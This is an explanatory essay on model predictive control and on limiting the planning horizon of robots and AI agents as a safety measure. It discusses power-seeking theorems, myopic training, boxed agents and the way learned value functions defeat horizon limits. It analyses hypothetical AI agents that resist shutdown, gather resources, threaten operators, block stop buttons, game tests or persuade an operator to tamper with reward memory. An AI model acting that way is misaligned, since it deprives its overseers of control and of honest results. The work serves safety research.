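# Limiting how far ahead robots and other physical agents plan, as a safety measure

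## How machines plan over a fixed horizon

Receding-horizon control steers a machine by repeatedly making short plans. A computer simulates a fixed stretch of the future, chooses the actions with the best simulated outcome, has the machine carry out the first of them, and then plans again from the state the machine has actually reached. The length of that stretch, in steps or seconds, is the planning horizon, H. Engineers call the method model predictive control (MPC) when the computer solves an optimisation problem over a model of the machine at every update, though many use the two names interchangeably.

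Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces the idea to a 1963 paper by A. Propoi and notes that other researchers reinvented it several times in the 1960s. Computers were then too slow for it to have much impact. Chemical plants adopted it in the 1970s because their processes change slowly enough for the computers of the time to finish each calculation before it was needed. Better algorithms and faster processors have since made the method usable on machines that fall over if a calculation finishes late.

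### One update of a walking robot

In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) ran MPC on the Unitree H1, a full-sized humanoid robot, with a horizon of half a second. Their planner uses 10-millisecond steps, so H is 50 steps.

Each update begins with an estimate of the robot's state, meaning the positions and velocities of its body and joints. Motion-capture cameras measure the body's position and orientation, and sensors in the joints measure their angles. A physics simulator then simulates the robot's motion from that state for 50 time steps under a candidate sequence of joint commands. The planner scores the simulated motion, penalizing a leaning torso, distance from the target position, feet that depart from the gait pattern, wasted effort and several other faults. It then calculates how a small change in each command would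 change the score, adjusts the commands to improve the score, and sends the first part of the sequence to the motors.

About 20 milliseconds later, a new plan replaces the old one. The robot carries out roughly two steps of each fifty-step plan and uses the rest only as a first guess for the next plan. The simulator never matches the real robot exactly, and frequent replanning corrects the difference before it grows. Other planners search by sampling. They draw hundreds of action sequences at random, simulate each one, and then draw new ones similar to the best.

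The quantity that the planner minimises has a standard form. In Grüne's notation, with H for the horizon, it is

J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(H−1), u(H−1)) + F(x(H))

Here x(j) is the predicted state after j steps and u(j) is the action at that step. The function ℓ is the stage cost, which is added at every step; for the walking robot it is the weighted sum of the penalties. The function F is the terminal cost, a score for the last state the planner simulates. The plan must also satisfy constraints, which rule out, for example, forces that the motors cannot produce. No term in J refers to a moment after step H, so the later future can affect the plan only through F or through something the designer has written into ℓ, such as a target position across the room.

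### Rewards, values and world models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from trial and error, usually write the same problem as maximizing total reward instead of minimizing total cost. At each step, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards more, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, calls an agent with γ near zero short-sighted. A γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when the task never ends.

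*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ with an agent at a fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 200 after a delay of four steps. With γ at 0.4, the delayed 200 is worth 5.12 and the agent goes left; with γ at 0.5, it is worth 12.5 and the agent goes right. Raising γ gradually can also switch an agent's choice abruptly and then switch it back. At a second fork, the left branch gives 10, while the right branch gives nothing, then 50, then takes 50 away. Agents with γ of 0.2 or less go left, and so do agents with γ of 0.8 or more. Those in between go right and end with nothing, because they give the gain more weight than the loss that follows one step later.

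A value function estimates the total future reward from a given state. A world model predicts what will follow from an action, often in a compressed internal representation that humans cannot read as a picture of the scene. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates the two, excluding value functions from world models because they rate how good a state is without predicting how the world will change. The difference matters for any limit on planning, because capping the number of steps a world model simulates does not limit how far into the future a value function counts rewards.

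### Four kinds of planner

In classical MPC, engineers model the machine from its physics and choose the costs by hand. Grüne describes two versions. The first has a terminal cost F and a set of permitted end states. From each of these states, some action must keep the machine within the set and lower F by at least that action's stage cost. This makes F large enough to cover the costs incurred after the plan ends. If this condition holds and the costs meet some technical bounds, the machine provably settles at its intended operating point. The second version has no terminal cost or restriction on end states. Its proof requires a sufficiently long horizon H, with the required length depending on the stage cost. In both versions, performance approaches that of an ideal controller with an unlimited horizon as H grows.

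DeepMind's MuZero plans by tree search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that turns the current observation into an internal state. For any proposed action, it then predicts the next internal state, the reward, the value, and a policy, meaning a set of probabilities over which action to take next. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari video games. These extend a tree of possible continuations and go deeper along the promising ones. MuZero has no single planning horizon H. The training sequences cover five steps, the number of simulations limits the depth of the tree, and the value estimate stands in for what happens beyond the end of each branch. When the researchers cut the search to a single simulation, which leaves the policy network to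 choose alone, MuZero still played Atari well. They took this as a sign that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training.

Dreamer goes further in that direction and does not search at all when it acts. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced the first version in *Dream to Control* (2019). The agent learns a world model from recorded experience and uses it to generate short simulated sequences, whose length is called the imagination horizon. It uses these sequences to train an actor, which picks an action for each state, and a critic, which is a value function. The critic is included because an agent that counts only the rewards inside the imagination horizon behaves shortsightedly. In the third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the horizon is 16 steps. That agent takes its actions straight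 from the actor, "without lookahead planning", so there is no simulated future to shorten when it acts. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this arrangement as moving the computation for planning into training.

TD-MPC keeps the search but makes it very short. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes the second version, which controls simulated robots and animal-like bodies. At every step, the planner considers 512 sequences of three actions each, a few of them proposed by a learned policy. It runs them through a world model and scores each by its predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of the value of its final state. It then draws a new batch around the 64 best and repeats this for six or eight rounds before the body carries out the first action. The learned value function plays the role of F in the MPC formula.

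### Planning, effective and task horizons

Suppose a robot takes ten minutes to clear a workshop floor. As it walks, it plans its movements half a second ahead and makes a new plan 50 times a second. The task horizon, the length of the whole job, is ten minutes, but the planning horizon, the length of time each plan covers, is only half a second. The robot makes 30,000 of these plans during the job.

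The effective horizon is how far ahead consequences still influence the robot's choice of action, whether or not the planner simulates them. It cannot be worked out from the other two figures alone. If the planner only adds up stage costs over the half second, the effective horizon is also half a second. If it also adds a learned estimate of how much of the floor will be clear at the end, consequences several minutes away affect which way the robot steps now, even though the simulation still covers only half a second.

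When a robot that plans only a short way ahead does a long job, its direction often comes from outside the plan. In *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), four humanoids danced in public for four minutes using plans that reached 1.2 seconds ahead. Before the show, a workstation took about 11 minutes to convert a recording of a human dancer into a reference motion, which the planner only had to follow. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) uses a video model to generate six images of the job in progress, and a robot arm pursues them in turn, planning two steps and executing one. PILOT is a hierarchical planner, in which an upper layer sets subgoals and a lower layer with a short horizon reaches them.

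A task can take far longer than the period an agent plans over. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Their discount factor of 0.997 puts most of the weight on rewards from the next few hundred actions, or about 17 seconds of play. To guide the agent through the longer task, the researchers gave it a fixed list of intermediate tasks, one after another. The agent reached a diamond in 0.7 percent of its hour-long episodes.

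Some papers use "effective horizon" in a narrower sense. Samiei and colleagues define it as 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps that holds all but a chosen small fraction of the discount weight, which is 459 steps for the same γ when that fraction is 1 percent. The first definition does not give a hard cutoff, because about 37 percent of the weight lies beyond 1/(1−γ) steps. In the sections that follow, "effective horizon" always has the wider meaning, and 1/(1−γ) is written as a formula.

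In TD-MPC2, on a standard set of simulated bodies, H is 3 steps, 1/(1−γ) is 100 steps and an episode lasts 500 steps. Hansen and colleagues set γ by a rule that raises it, within limits, as episodes get longer. A longer task therefore lengthens the agent's outlook while H stays at 3, so inspecting H alone would not reveal the change.

### What sets the length of the horizon

Designers first choose the horizon H to suit how fast the body moves. When Zhang and colleagues gave their dancing robot a horizon of 0.6 seconds, it fell. The dance movement took 1.1 seconds, so the next foothold lay outside the plan. The controller corrected errors mainly by bending the knee instead of moving the foot, and the knee exceeded its limit. With a horizon of 1.2 seconds, the robot placed its feet in time and kept its balance. Other motions need different horizons, and the H1 robot trotted in place with a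 horizon of half a second.

Computing time limits how long the horizon can be. The dancing robot's computer needed 15 milliseconds on average to solve for a horizon of 0.8 seconds, 20.6 for 1.2 seconds and 24.3 for 1.4 seconds. It updates the plan 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per update, so the longest workable horizon was about 1.2 seconds. A planner can look further ahead in the same time if it does less computation for the distant part of the plan. *Right Model, Right Time* (2026) reports simulations of a two-legged robot whose planner uses a detailed model of the body for the near future and a simpler one after that, which cuts the solving time. The robot became unstable in some settings, possibly because those settings also shortened the horizon.

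The third limit is the model's accuracy. Each prediction starts from the previously predicted state, so errors accumulate, and beyond some point extra steps add more error than information. Liu and colleagues say their arm plans only a short way ahead because of this and the computation required. MuZero's results are consistent with this explanation. In Go, its learned model performed as well as a perfect one, even in searches about a hundred times longer than those it had trained on. In Atari, more search brought little improvement, and none past roughly 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to a less accurate model.

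Designers also need to fit the discount factor to the task. In grid-world experiments by Samiei and colleagues, the best value of 1/(1−γ) was 16 steps when the items to collect lay close together and 32 when they were scattered. It rose to 128 in a set of four rooms with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit. Short horizons are common in robotics because robots move quickly and their models are imperfect. When rewards are remote, good engineering requires a longer outlook, which a designer can often provide without changing H.

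The safety proposal is to restrict H deliberately. If H is kept to seconds, a machine should be unable to form plans that run over hours or days, including plans to gather resources or to avoid being switched off. The proposal is appealing because H is a single number, which a designer can set and an inspector might be able to check. However, a learned value function or a higher planning layer may let a machine's choices take account of outcomes beyond H, and designers may work around the limit when harder tasks and competition give them reason to.

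## Why a short horizon might make a machine safer

A short horizon is meant to limit the harm from badly specified goals. Engineers who write a reward function will probably get some of it wrong, and a capable machine may then pursue the wrong thing very effectively. Gathering resources and guarding against being switched off take effort now and bring benefits later, so a planner that gives no weight to what happens later has no reason to do either.

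### Holtman's short-time-horizon agent

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) defines a short-time-horizon agent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed humans at general problem solving. The agent plans only N steps ahead but goes on acting indefinitely. At each step, it builds a "planning world", a model of the future that ends after N steps, and uses it to work out its next action. Holtman calls the agent a counterfactual planner because the designer has deliberately made this model false: the real world continues after N steps.

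Holtman's earlier *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) writes the same kind of cut-off as a recursion. Let Vₙ(s) be the value of state s when n steps of planning remain. Then

V₀(s) = 0

Vₙ₊₁(s) = the maximum, over all actions, of the expected value of R(s, s′) + γVₙ(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and R(s, s′) is the reward for moving there. The agent takes the action that achieves the maximum when the full number of steps remains. The first line is the safety feature, because it gives zero value to everything after the last simulated step. TD-MPC2 replaces that zero with a learned estimate of future reward, so it does not fit the definition even though it simulates only three steps.

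Holtman claims three benefits. The first is that an agent that plans N steps ahead never starts building a new capability that would take more than N steps to pay off. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one unit of reward per box and carries one box a minute. It could instead spend ten minutes building a trolley and then carry three boxes a minute. Both options earn 15 units in the first 15 minutes, so the robot builds the trolley if it plans 16 minutes ahead but not if it plans 14 minutes ahead. The limit should make the robot easier to oversee, since anyone puzzled by one of its actions need only look for a payoff within the next N steps.

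The second benefit is that the designer has less to get right in the reward function. If the function assigns the wrong value to events that can happen only in the far future, the error has no immediate effect on safety, because the agent ignores those events when it plans.

The third reason is that a short horizon is a weakness people could exploit "if it would ever come to an all-out fight". Opponents who can look beyond the agent's horizon of N steps can prepare measures that it will not counter until it is too late. For instance, they might cut off the supply of fresh batteries to a robot that plans only minutes ahead.

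### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The first benefit matters most if machines with long horizons really do tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of that claim. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function attaches a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the most reward. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

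POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In one example, the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in a single state forever, and its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

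The proofs work by counting reward functions. If shutdown is the best outcome under a reward function, swapping its reward with that of another state in which the agent could remain makes staying on best. When there is one shutdown state and many alternatives, more of these swapped versions favor staying on than favor shutdown. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies reaches one "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others.

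Some of the results hold for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. They show that when the options after one action include an exact copy of the options after another, and more besides, the first action tends to be optimal and to lead to states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues say this symmetry requirement is hard to satisfy. The result about shutdown applies to many more environments, but it assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

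At γ = 0, an agent considers only the reward of the next state. If that reward is equally likely to be high on either side of a fork, the agent has no tendency to choose the side with more options, which is some support for short horizons. However, in one state of the example with random rewards, the agent can stay put or visit a neighboring state that immediately sends it back. The POWER of this state is 7/12 when γ is close to 1 and rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 0, so for a short-sighted agent it is as good as a state with two places to stay. The POWER of shutdown is 1/2 at every γ, so even an agent that looks one step ahead does better, on average, with two options than with one.

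The theorems therefore do not identify a safe horizon. They also describe optimal policies that discount the future smoothly or not at all, rather than a planner that ignores everything beyond N steps and then replans. A later section covers measurements of power in small simulated gridworlds, which address the effect of the horizon more directly.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems do much less to establish a danger than people who use them suppose. He says an argument for catastrophe would need to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but Turner and colleagues prove something about keeping options open. Their definition of power is also so broad that an agent rating shutdown as the best outcome would count as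 seeking power by shutting itself down.

Thorstad also objects that the counting treats all ways of assigning rewards to states alike, even though designers try to choose a good reward function. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts make helping the wrong choice, but that gives no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

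A thought experiment called Dreamland applies the objection to shutdown. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favor entering it. A sophisticated agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, we can't predict much about its behavior by counting states, and the original argument about shutdown fails too. Or the agent might really enter the network, which would give designers an easy way to make it harmless.

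Thorstad also examines an older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which is relevant to horizons because its agent plans up to a fixed last step. The agent divides resources among the regions of a toy universe. It strips a region it is indifferent to whenever it can make better use of what it gains elsewhere. In the simplest version, the agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling one bit in such a region and uses that energy to set a bit in a region it values. The exchange takes two moves, so a planner with a horizon of two or three steps could find it worthwhile. A finite horizon prevents the agent from taking resources in this way only when it would need longer than the horizon to benefit from them.

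Thorstad argues that the theorems only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe, which does not show that powerful machines would be safe. If he is right, the theorems are also weak evidence that a limit on planning is needed. But he also asks whether a simple technical change would remove each predicted threat, and a horizon limit that worked would be such a change.

### Short-sighted training and a sealed room

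*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) discusses myopic reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximizes only the reward for the present step. The paper suggests that this kind of agent might be less prone to problems such as disabling its off switch, because that behavior might bring reward only after several steps. A person trains the agent by rating individual actions. A trainer who can't do a backflip can still teach a simulated body to do one if they can tell which movements help.

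With a myopic agent, the trainer must work out which earlier actions led to a later success, a problem known as credit assignment that the learning algorithm normally solves. Leike and colleagues say this limits the agent's ingenuity and therefore its performance, and leaves the user responsible for avoiding harmful long-term consequences. They recommend myopic agents for tasks in which people can easily judge each action, and as components of more capable systems.

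Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists a "limited planning horizon" among its possible safeguards. The limit applies during training, so that no update to the agent depends on outcomes beyond a set time. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. If training rewards it for the final result, it can learn to write weak tests that its program will easily pass. If the rewards for the program never affect how the test-writing step is trained, the agent has no incentive to write weak tests.

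Shah and colleagues admit that a short horizon reduces performance, and that a naive version might produce agents incapable of the long-term planning that many uses require. They propose that a trusted overseer reward steps that look sensible given the longer-term aim. The overseer would give little credit for a weak test, even without noticing how the agent could exploit it. Shah and colleagues expect that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, though with less scope than under ordinary training. The developers of this combination of a short horizon and an overseer's approval call it MONA. When the paper appeared, researchers had not tried most of the proposals in this group on frontier systems, with MONA the exception.

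Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, come closest to a proof. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator inside. It maximizes reward only for the current episode, which has a fixed maximum number of steps. The episode always ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so it has no use for power outside the room.

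This argument has a gap. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and the agent might hypothesize that the stored number is what counts. It could then try to persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that later alters the memory. To make the agent abandon such hypotheses, Cohen and colleagues give each world model a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs during an episode. They assume that a model that tracks the outside world during an episode needs more memory than one that tracks only the room. Under that assumption, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually plans only with models in which influencing the outside world earns it no reward.

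The proof covers only the agent's eventual behavior, and the paper gives only informal reasons for confidence about the period before that. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. A bigger obstacle for robots is that the proof depends on the room as well as the short horizon. A warehouse robot works and receives its rewards in the outside world, so changing that world is useful to it in every episode.

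### Harm within the horizon

One objection to all these designs is that a capable machine can do great harm in a short time. A humanoid that plans half a second ahead can still hit someone within that half second. Defenders of horizon limits can reply that the limits are meant to prevent long schemes, and that limits on speed and force are the right protection against a blow. This reply is fair for a machine whose actions are all small movements, but weaker when a single action can start a large process, such as lighting a furnace or sending orders to a fleet of vehicles.

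The limit also helps less if a harmful plan would pay off quickly. Holtman describes an agent that earns reward for making paperclips and has no horizon limit. It might find that it can get people's help by threatening them, and that the threats work better if it first blocks access to its stop button. An agent with a limit would find this worthwhile only if blocking the button, making the threat and receiving the extra paperclips all fitted within N steps, which is hardly possible if those steps last half a second but might be possible if they last a day.

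Cohen and colleagues consider a similar danger in their sealed room, where the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That answer doesn't work for a robot that can already act in the outside world directly. Holtman's general advice, which applies better to robots, is to give a powerful agent several independent safeguards because no single technique removes all the risk. Besides a stop button, Holtman suggests a timer that halts the agent after a set number of steps, and an automatic stop if its estimated ability to achieve its goals rises too high.

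### A window that keeps moving

The horizon of a receding-horizon planner moves forward with every step, which makes its preferences inconsistent over time. In Holtman's recursion, a plan made with N steps remaining assumes that the agent will choose its next action with N − 1 steps remaining. But at the next step, the agent plans with N steps again. An outcome that had no value because it was beyond the horizon now counts, so the agent may abandon the plan it has just begun.

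This can undermine the first of Holtman's benefits. Suppose the warehouse robot starts out carrying one box a minute, and can spend any minute improving its equipment, which raises its carrying rate by 20 percent each time. It plans seven minutes ahead without discounting. It would move seven boxes by carrying the whole time, but 7.2 by improving its equipment for one minute and carrying for six, so it improves its equipment first. A minute later, its rate is 1.2 boxes a minute. Over the next seven minutes, it would move 8.4 boxes by carrying the whole time and 8.64 by improving first, so it improves its equipment again. The comparison favors improvement every minute, so after half an hour the robot could carry boxes about 237 times as fast as at the start but would not have moved any.

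No plan in this example looks more than seven minutes ahead, and each improvement would make up for the time spent on it within those seven minutes. Yet the robot builds up its capabilities for as long as improvements are available. Real equipment would stop improving long before this, but the example shows that a series of short plans can have the same result as a long one. With a five-minute horizon, the robot would only carry boxes, because an improvement would not make up for the lost minute in time. To prevent this sort of growth, the horizon must be too short for even the smallest useful improvement to make up for the time spent on it. That may be much shorter than the horizon needed to rule out a large project like the trolley.

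A designer can avoid the inconsistency by fixing the end of the horizon, as Cohen and colleagues do with their episodes. All the steps in an episode then share one deadline. In a seven-minute episode, the warehouse robot would spend a minute or two on improvements and then carry boxes. But it would do the same in the next episode, so its equipment would keep improving unless someone reset it.

An agent with inconsistent preferences might also try to stop its future self from changing the plan, perhaps by altering its own software. Holtman's design gives the agent no reason to do this, because the agent simulates its later choices as though they shared the present deadline and so never predicts the conflict. Holtman notes that none of the paper's agents uses a learned model of its own decision-making when it builds its planning world. A robot whose world model had learned to predict its own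 controller would not have this protection.

### Whether useful work needs long-range goals

Another objection is that many valuable jobs take months or years, so a machine that ignores everything beyond a few minutes would be of little use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in reply that short-horizon systems can serve long-range human goals. People can keep the long-range goal and give machines the short tasks that contribute to it. If an architect is responsible for how a cathedral will look in 50 years, a builder can lay one course of bricks without caring about that.

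The disagreement is largely about who can do the architect's job. Leike and colleagues point out that someone has to see how each piece contributes to the result and watch for delayed harm. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful, because people can often recognize a good step that they would not have thought of themselves. For example, a programmer may see at once that a test covers an important case, even if they had not thought of writing it. Carlsmith's division of labor should work when people can judge the pieces this way, but when the value of a step becomes clear only years later, a short-horizon machine can do no better than the person directing it.

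Even if the arrangement works, designers may not choose it. Thorstad quotes Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk, which includes the premise that there will be strong incentives to build powerful systems that act as agents. Paying people to divide up and check a machine's work is slow and expensive. A company could save money by having another machine set the subgoals, but then the system as a whole would plan far ahead again, even if the robot carrying them out still planned only half a second ahead.

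### What argument can settle without data

Some claims about short horizons need no experiment. If a planner gives zero value to everything after step N and works as defined, no reward after that step can affect its choice. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that limiting a planner to a fixed number of steps makes its decision tree decidable, meaning that some procedure is certain to finish checking it. The paper describes the drawback as strategic blindness to long-term consequences. Checking the tree may still be impractical, because ten possible actions at each of 50 steps give 10^50 possible sequences.

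It is much harder to prove that shortening the horizon always makes a machine safer. The appendix "No Guarantees" in *MONA* (2025), the paper on short-sighted training with an overseer's approval, explains that an agent with a longer horizon can receive less total reward than one with a shorter horizon. This is because a strategy that looks good over a medium period may turn out badly over a long one, as at the fork where agents with a middling discount factor end up with nothing. A short-sighted agent can therefore stumble on a strategy that also produces a lot of reward in the long run. If the reward function is faulty, that strategy may be harmful, so *MONA* could not straightforwardly prove that short-sighted training rules out a class of exploits. *MONA* considers such accidents very unlikely in the real world, where exploits that take a long time to produce reward are hard to find without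 planning.

That is a judgment about the world, as are other premises in this debate. Cohen and colleagues checked their assumption about memory only roughly, by looking at learning programs on a public leaderboard. Among those that scored above the median, memory use rose with the size of the environment. For a robot, the most important unknown is how soon a harmful investment would break even. In the warehouse examples, the break-even points of 15 minutes for the trolley and six minutes for an improvement come from invented numbers. For a real machine, someone would have to measure them, and do so again whenever the machine acquired new tools.

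## How a value function carries a planner past its horizon

Holtman's agent assigns no value to the state at the end of each plan, but many planners assign it an estimated terminal value. If the estimate is exact, the planner makes the same choices as one with an unlimited horizon, however short its plans are.

### Why an exact estimate removes the limit

The optimal value V\*(s), the highest discounted reward obtainable from state s, satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the reward for the next action and the value of the state that follows:

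V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV\*(s′) ]

Here a is the action and s′ the next state. If the next state depends partly on chance, V\*(s′) is replaced by its average over the possible next states. An agent that always takes an action achieving this maximum is optimal, so an agent that already has V\* needs to look only one step ahead.

The V\* on the right obeys the same equation. Substituting the equation into itself gives a two-step version, and H − 1 substitutions give

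V\*(s) = max over a₀, …, a_{H−1} of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{H−1}r_{H−1} + γ^H V\*(s_H) ]

The expression in brackets is the score that an H-step planner gives a plan when V\* is its terminal value. The best plan therefore scores V\*(s) for every H of 1 or more, and its first action is one that an unlimited planner could also choose. The same argument applies at every later state.

Control engineers state the same result in terms of costs. Hu and Linnemann (2002), in *Toward infinite-horizon optimality in nonlinear model predictive control*, proved that a controller with a finite horizon is optimal over an infinite one if its terminal cost equals the lowest achievable future cost near the target. Grüne and Rantzer (2007), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, extended this to inexact terminal costs. Suppose that, within some region, the terminal cost overstates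 the lowest achievable future cost by at most η, and some action always lowers the terminal cost by at least that action's stage cost. Then, from any state where the plan ends in that region, the controller's total cost exceeds the optimum by at most η, a bound that does not depend on the horizon H.

The result needs an accurate model as well as an accurate terminal value. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, point out that real models are never perfect and that ordinary MPC plans a fixed sequence of actions, which cannot respond to chance events. In an unpredictable world, the plan's first action can differ from the optimal one even when the terminal value is exact.

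A value function can cover so many future steps because a computer builds it in advance, running the same recursion as Holtman's agent for many more rounds. After k rounds, the recursion gives V_k, the best reward obtainable in k steps. An H-step planner that uses V_k as its terminal value therefore plans H + k steps ahead. Training normally continues until the values stop changing much, by which point k may be very large.

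Short plans can speed this process up. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) train a value function on the results of N-step plans, using the current value function to estimate the rewards after each plan's last step. In a problem small enough to store every state's value in a table, each round of training lets the value function account for N more steps, so a hundred rounds with 32-step plans add 3,200 steps, even though no single plan covers more than 32.

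*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) calls these two stages off-line training and on-line play, and finds the same division in MPC and in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Limiting H restricts only the on-line stage. The off-line stage doesn't have to involve reinforcement learning. A path planner that searches backwards from a goal produces a tree of routes, with the remaining distance recorded at every point. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Hatch and Boots, 2021) uses that tree as the terminal cost of a short-horizon controller. An inspector who looked only for a trained neural network would miss the tree.

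### A robot that can fetch a tool

Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 now or fetch a tool. Fetching the tool earns nothing for five steps and then a reward of 10. The job ends when the robot collects either reward, and γ is 0.95. The delayed reward is worth 10 × 0.95^5 = 7.74 at the start, so an optimal robot fetches the tool.

With H = 3 and no terminal value, the planner adds up the rewards of three steps. Fetching the tool scores 0 and taking the immediate reward scores 1, so the robot takes the immediate reward. With an exact terminal value, the planner simulates the same three unrewarded steps towards the tool, but values the state it reaches at 9.03, because the reward of 10 is two steps further on. Multiplying by 0.95^3 gives fetching the tool a score of 7.74, so the robot fetches it. The table shows this score at several horizons.

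| H | Discounted reward within the plan | Exact value of the final state | γ^H | Score with terminal value | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.15 | 0.950 | 7.74 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.03 | 0.857 | 7.74 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.774 | 7.74 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.74 | 0 | 0.735 | 7.74 | 7.74 |

Without a terminal value, the robot fetches the tool only if the horizon H is at least 6. Adding a terminal value makes it fetch the tool at every horizon, and changing H then only changes which column the 7.74 appears in.

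The terminal value doesn't have to be accurate to have this effect. At H = 3, the robot fetches the tool whenever it values the final state above 1/0.857, or about 1.17. The true value is 9.03, so even an estimate that is 87 percent too low defeats the limit.

### When the estimate is wrong

Learned value functions always contain some error. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, give a bound on how much reward a planner can lose as a result:

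loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v ]

The loss is the difference between the discounted reward of an optimal agent and that of the planner. ε_v is the largest error of the value estimate at any state, and ε_p is the amount by which the search falls short of the best H-step plan. C covers errors in the model, and is zero if the model is perfect and otherwise grows with H. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the bound for TD-MPC-type planners.

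The factor γ^H in front of ε_v determines how much the learned estimate influences a plan's score. With γ at 0.95, the factor is 0.95 for a one-step plan, 0.86 for three steps, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. In TD-MPC2, with H at 3 and γ at 0.99, the factor is 0.97. If that agent earned the same reward at every step, its three simulated steps would account for about 3 percent of a plan's score and the value function for the other 97 percent.

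Shortening the horizon therefore gives the learned estimate more weight. Suppose the tool is useless, but the value function wrongly assigns 2 points to every state on the way to it. Setting out for the tool scores 2γ^H and taking the immediate reward scores 1, so the robot goes for the tool at any horizon up to 13 steps. At 14 steps or more, the discounted value is below 1 and the robot takes the immediate reward. Cutting H from 20 to 3 as a precaution would cause the mistake.

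Some designers shorten the horizon so that a value function can take over. The planner that Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) describe in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* trains several value functions and compares them. When they agree and their predictions are consistent with its simulations, it plans fewer steps to save computing time. The horizon H is therefore smallest when the planner relies most on its long-run estimate, so a small H would be misleading evidence that the planner considers only the near future.

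Sikchi and colleagues treat a planner with no terminal value as a special case in which the value estimate is zero everywhere. The estimate's error, ε_v, is then the largest value of V\* at any state, which can be as high as the maximum reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Holtman's design includes this error deliberately. An engineer who wants better performance will try to reduce it, and any reduction lengthens the machine's effective horizon.

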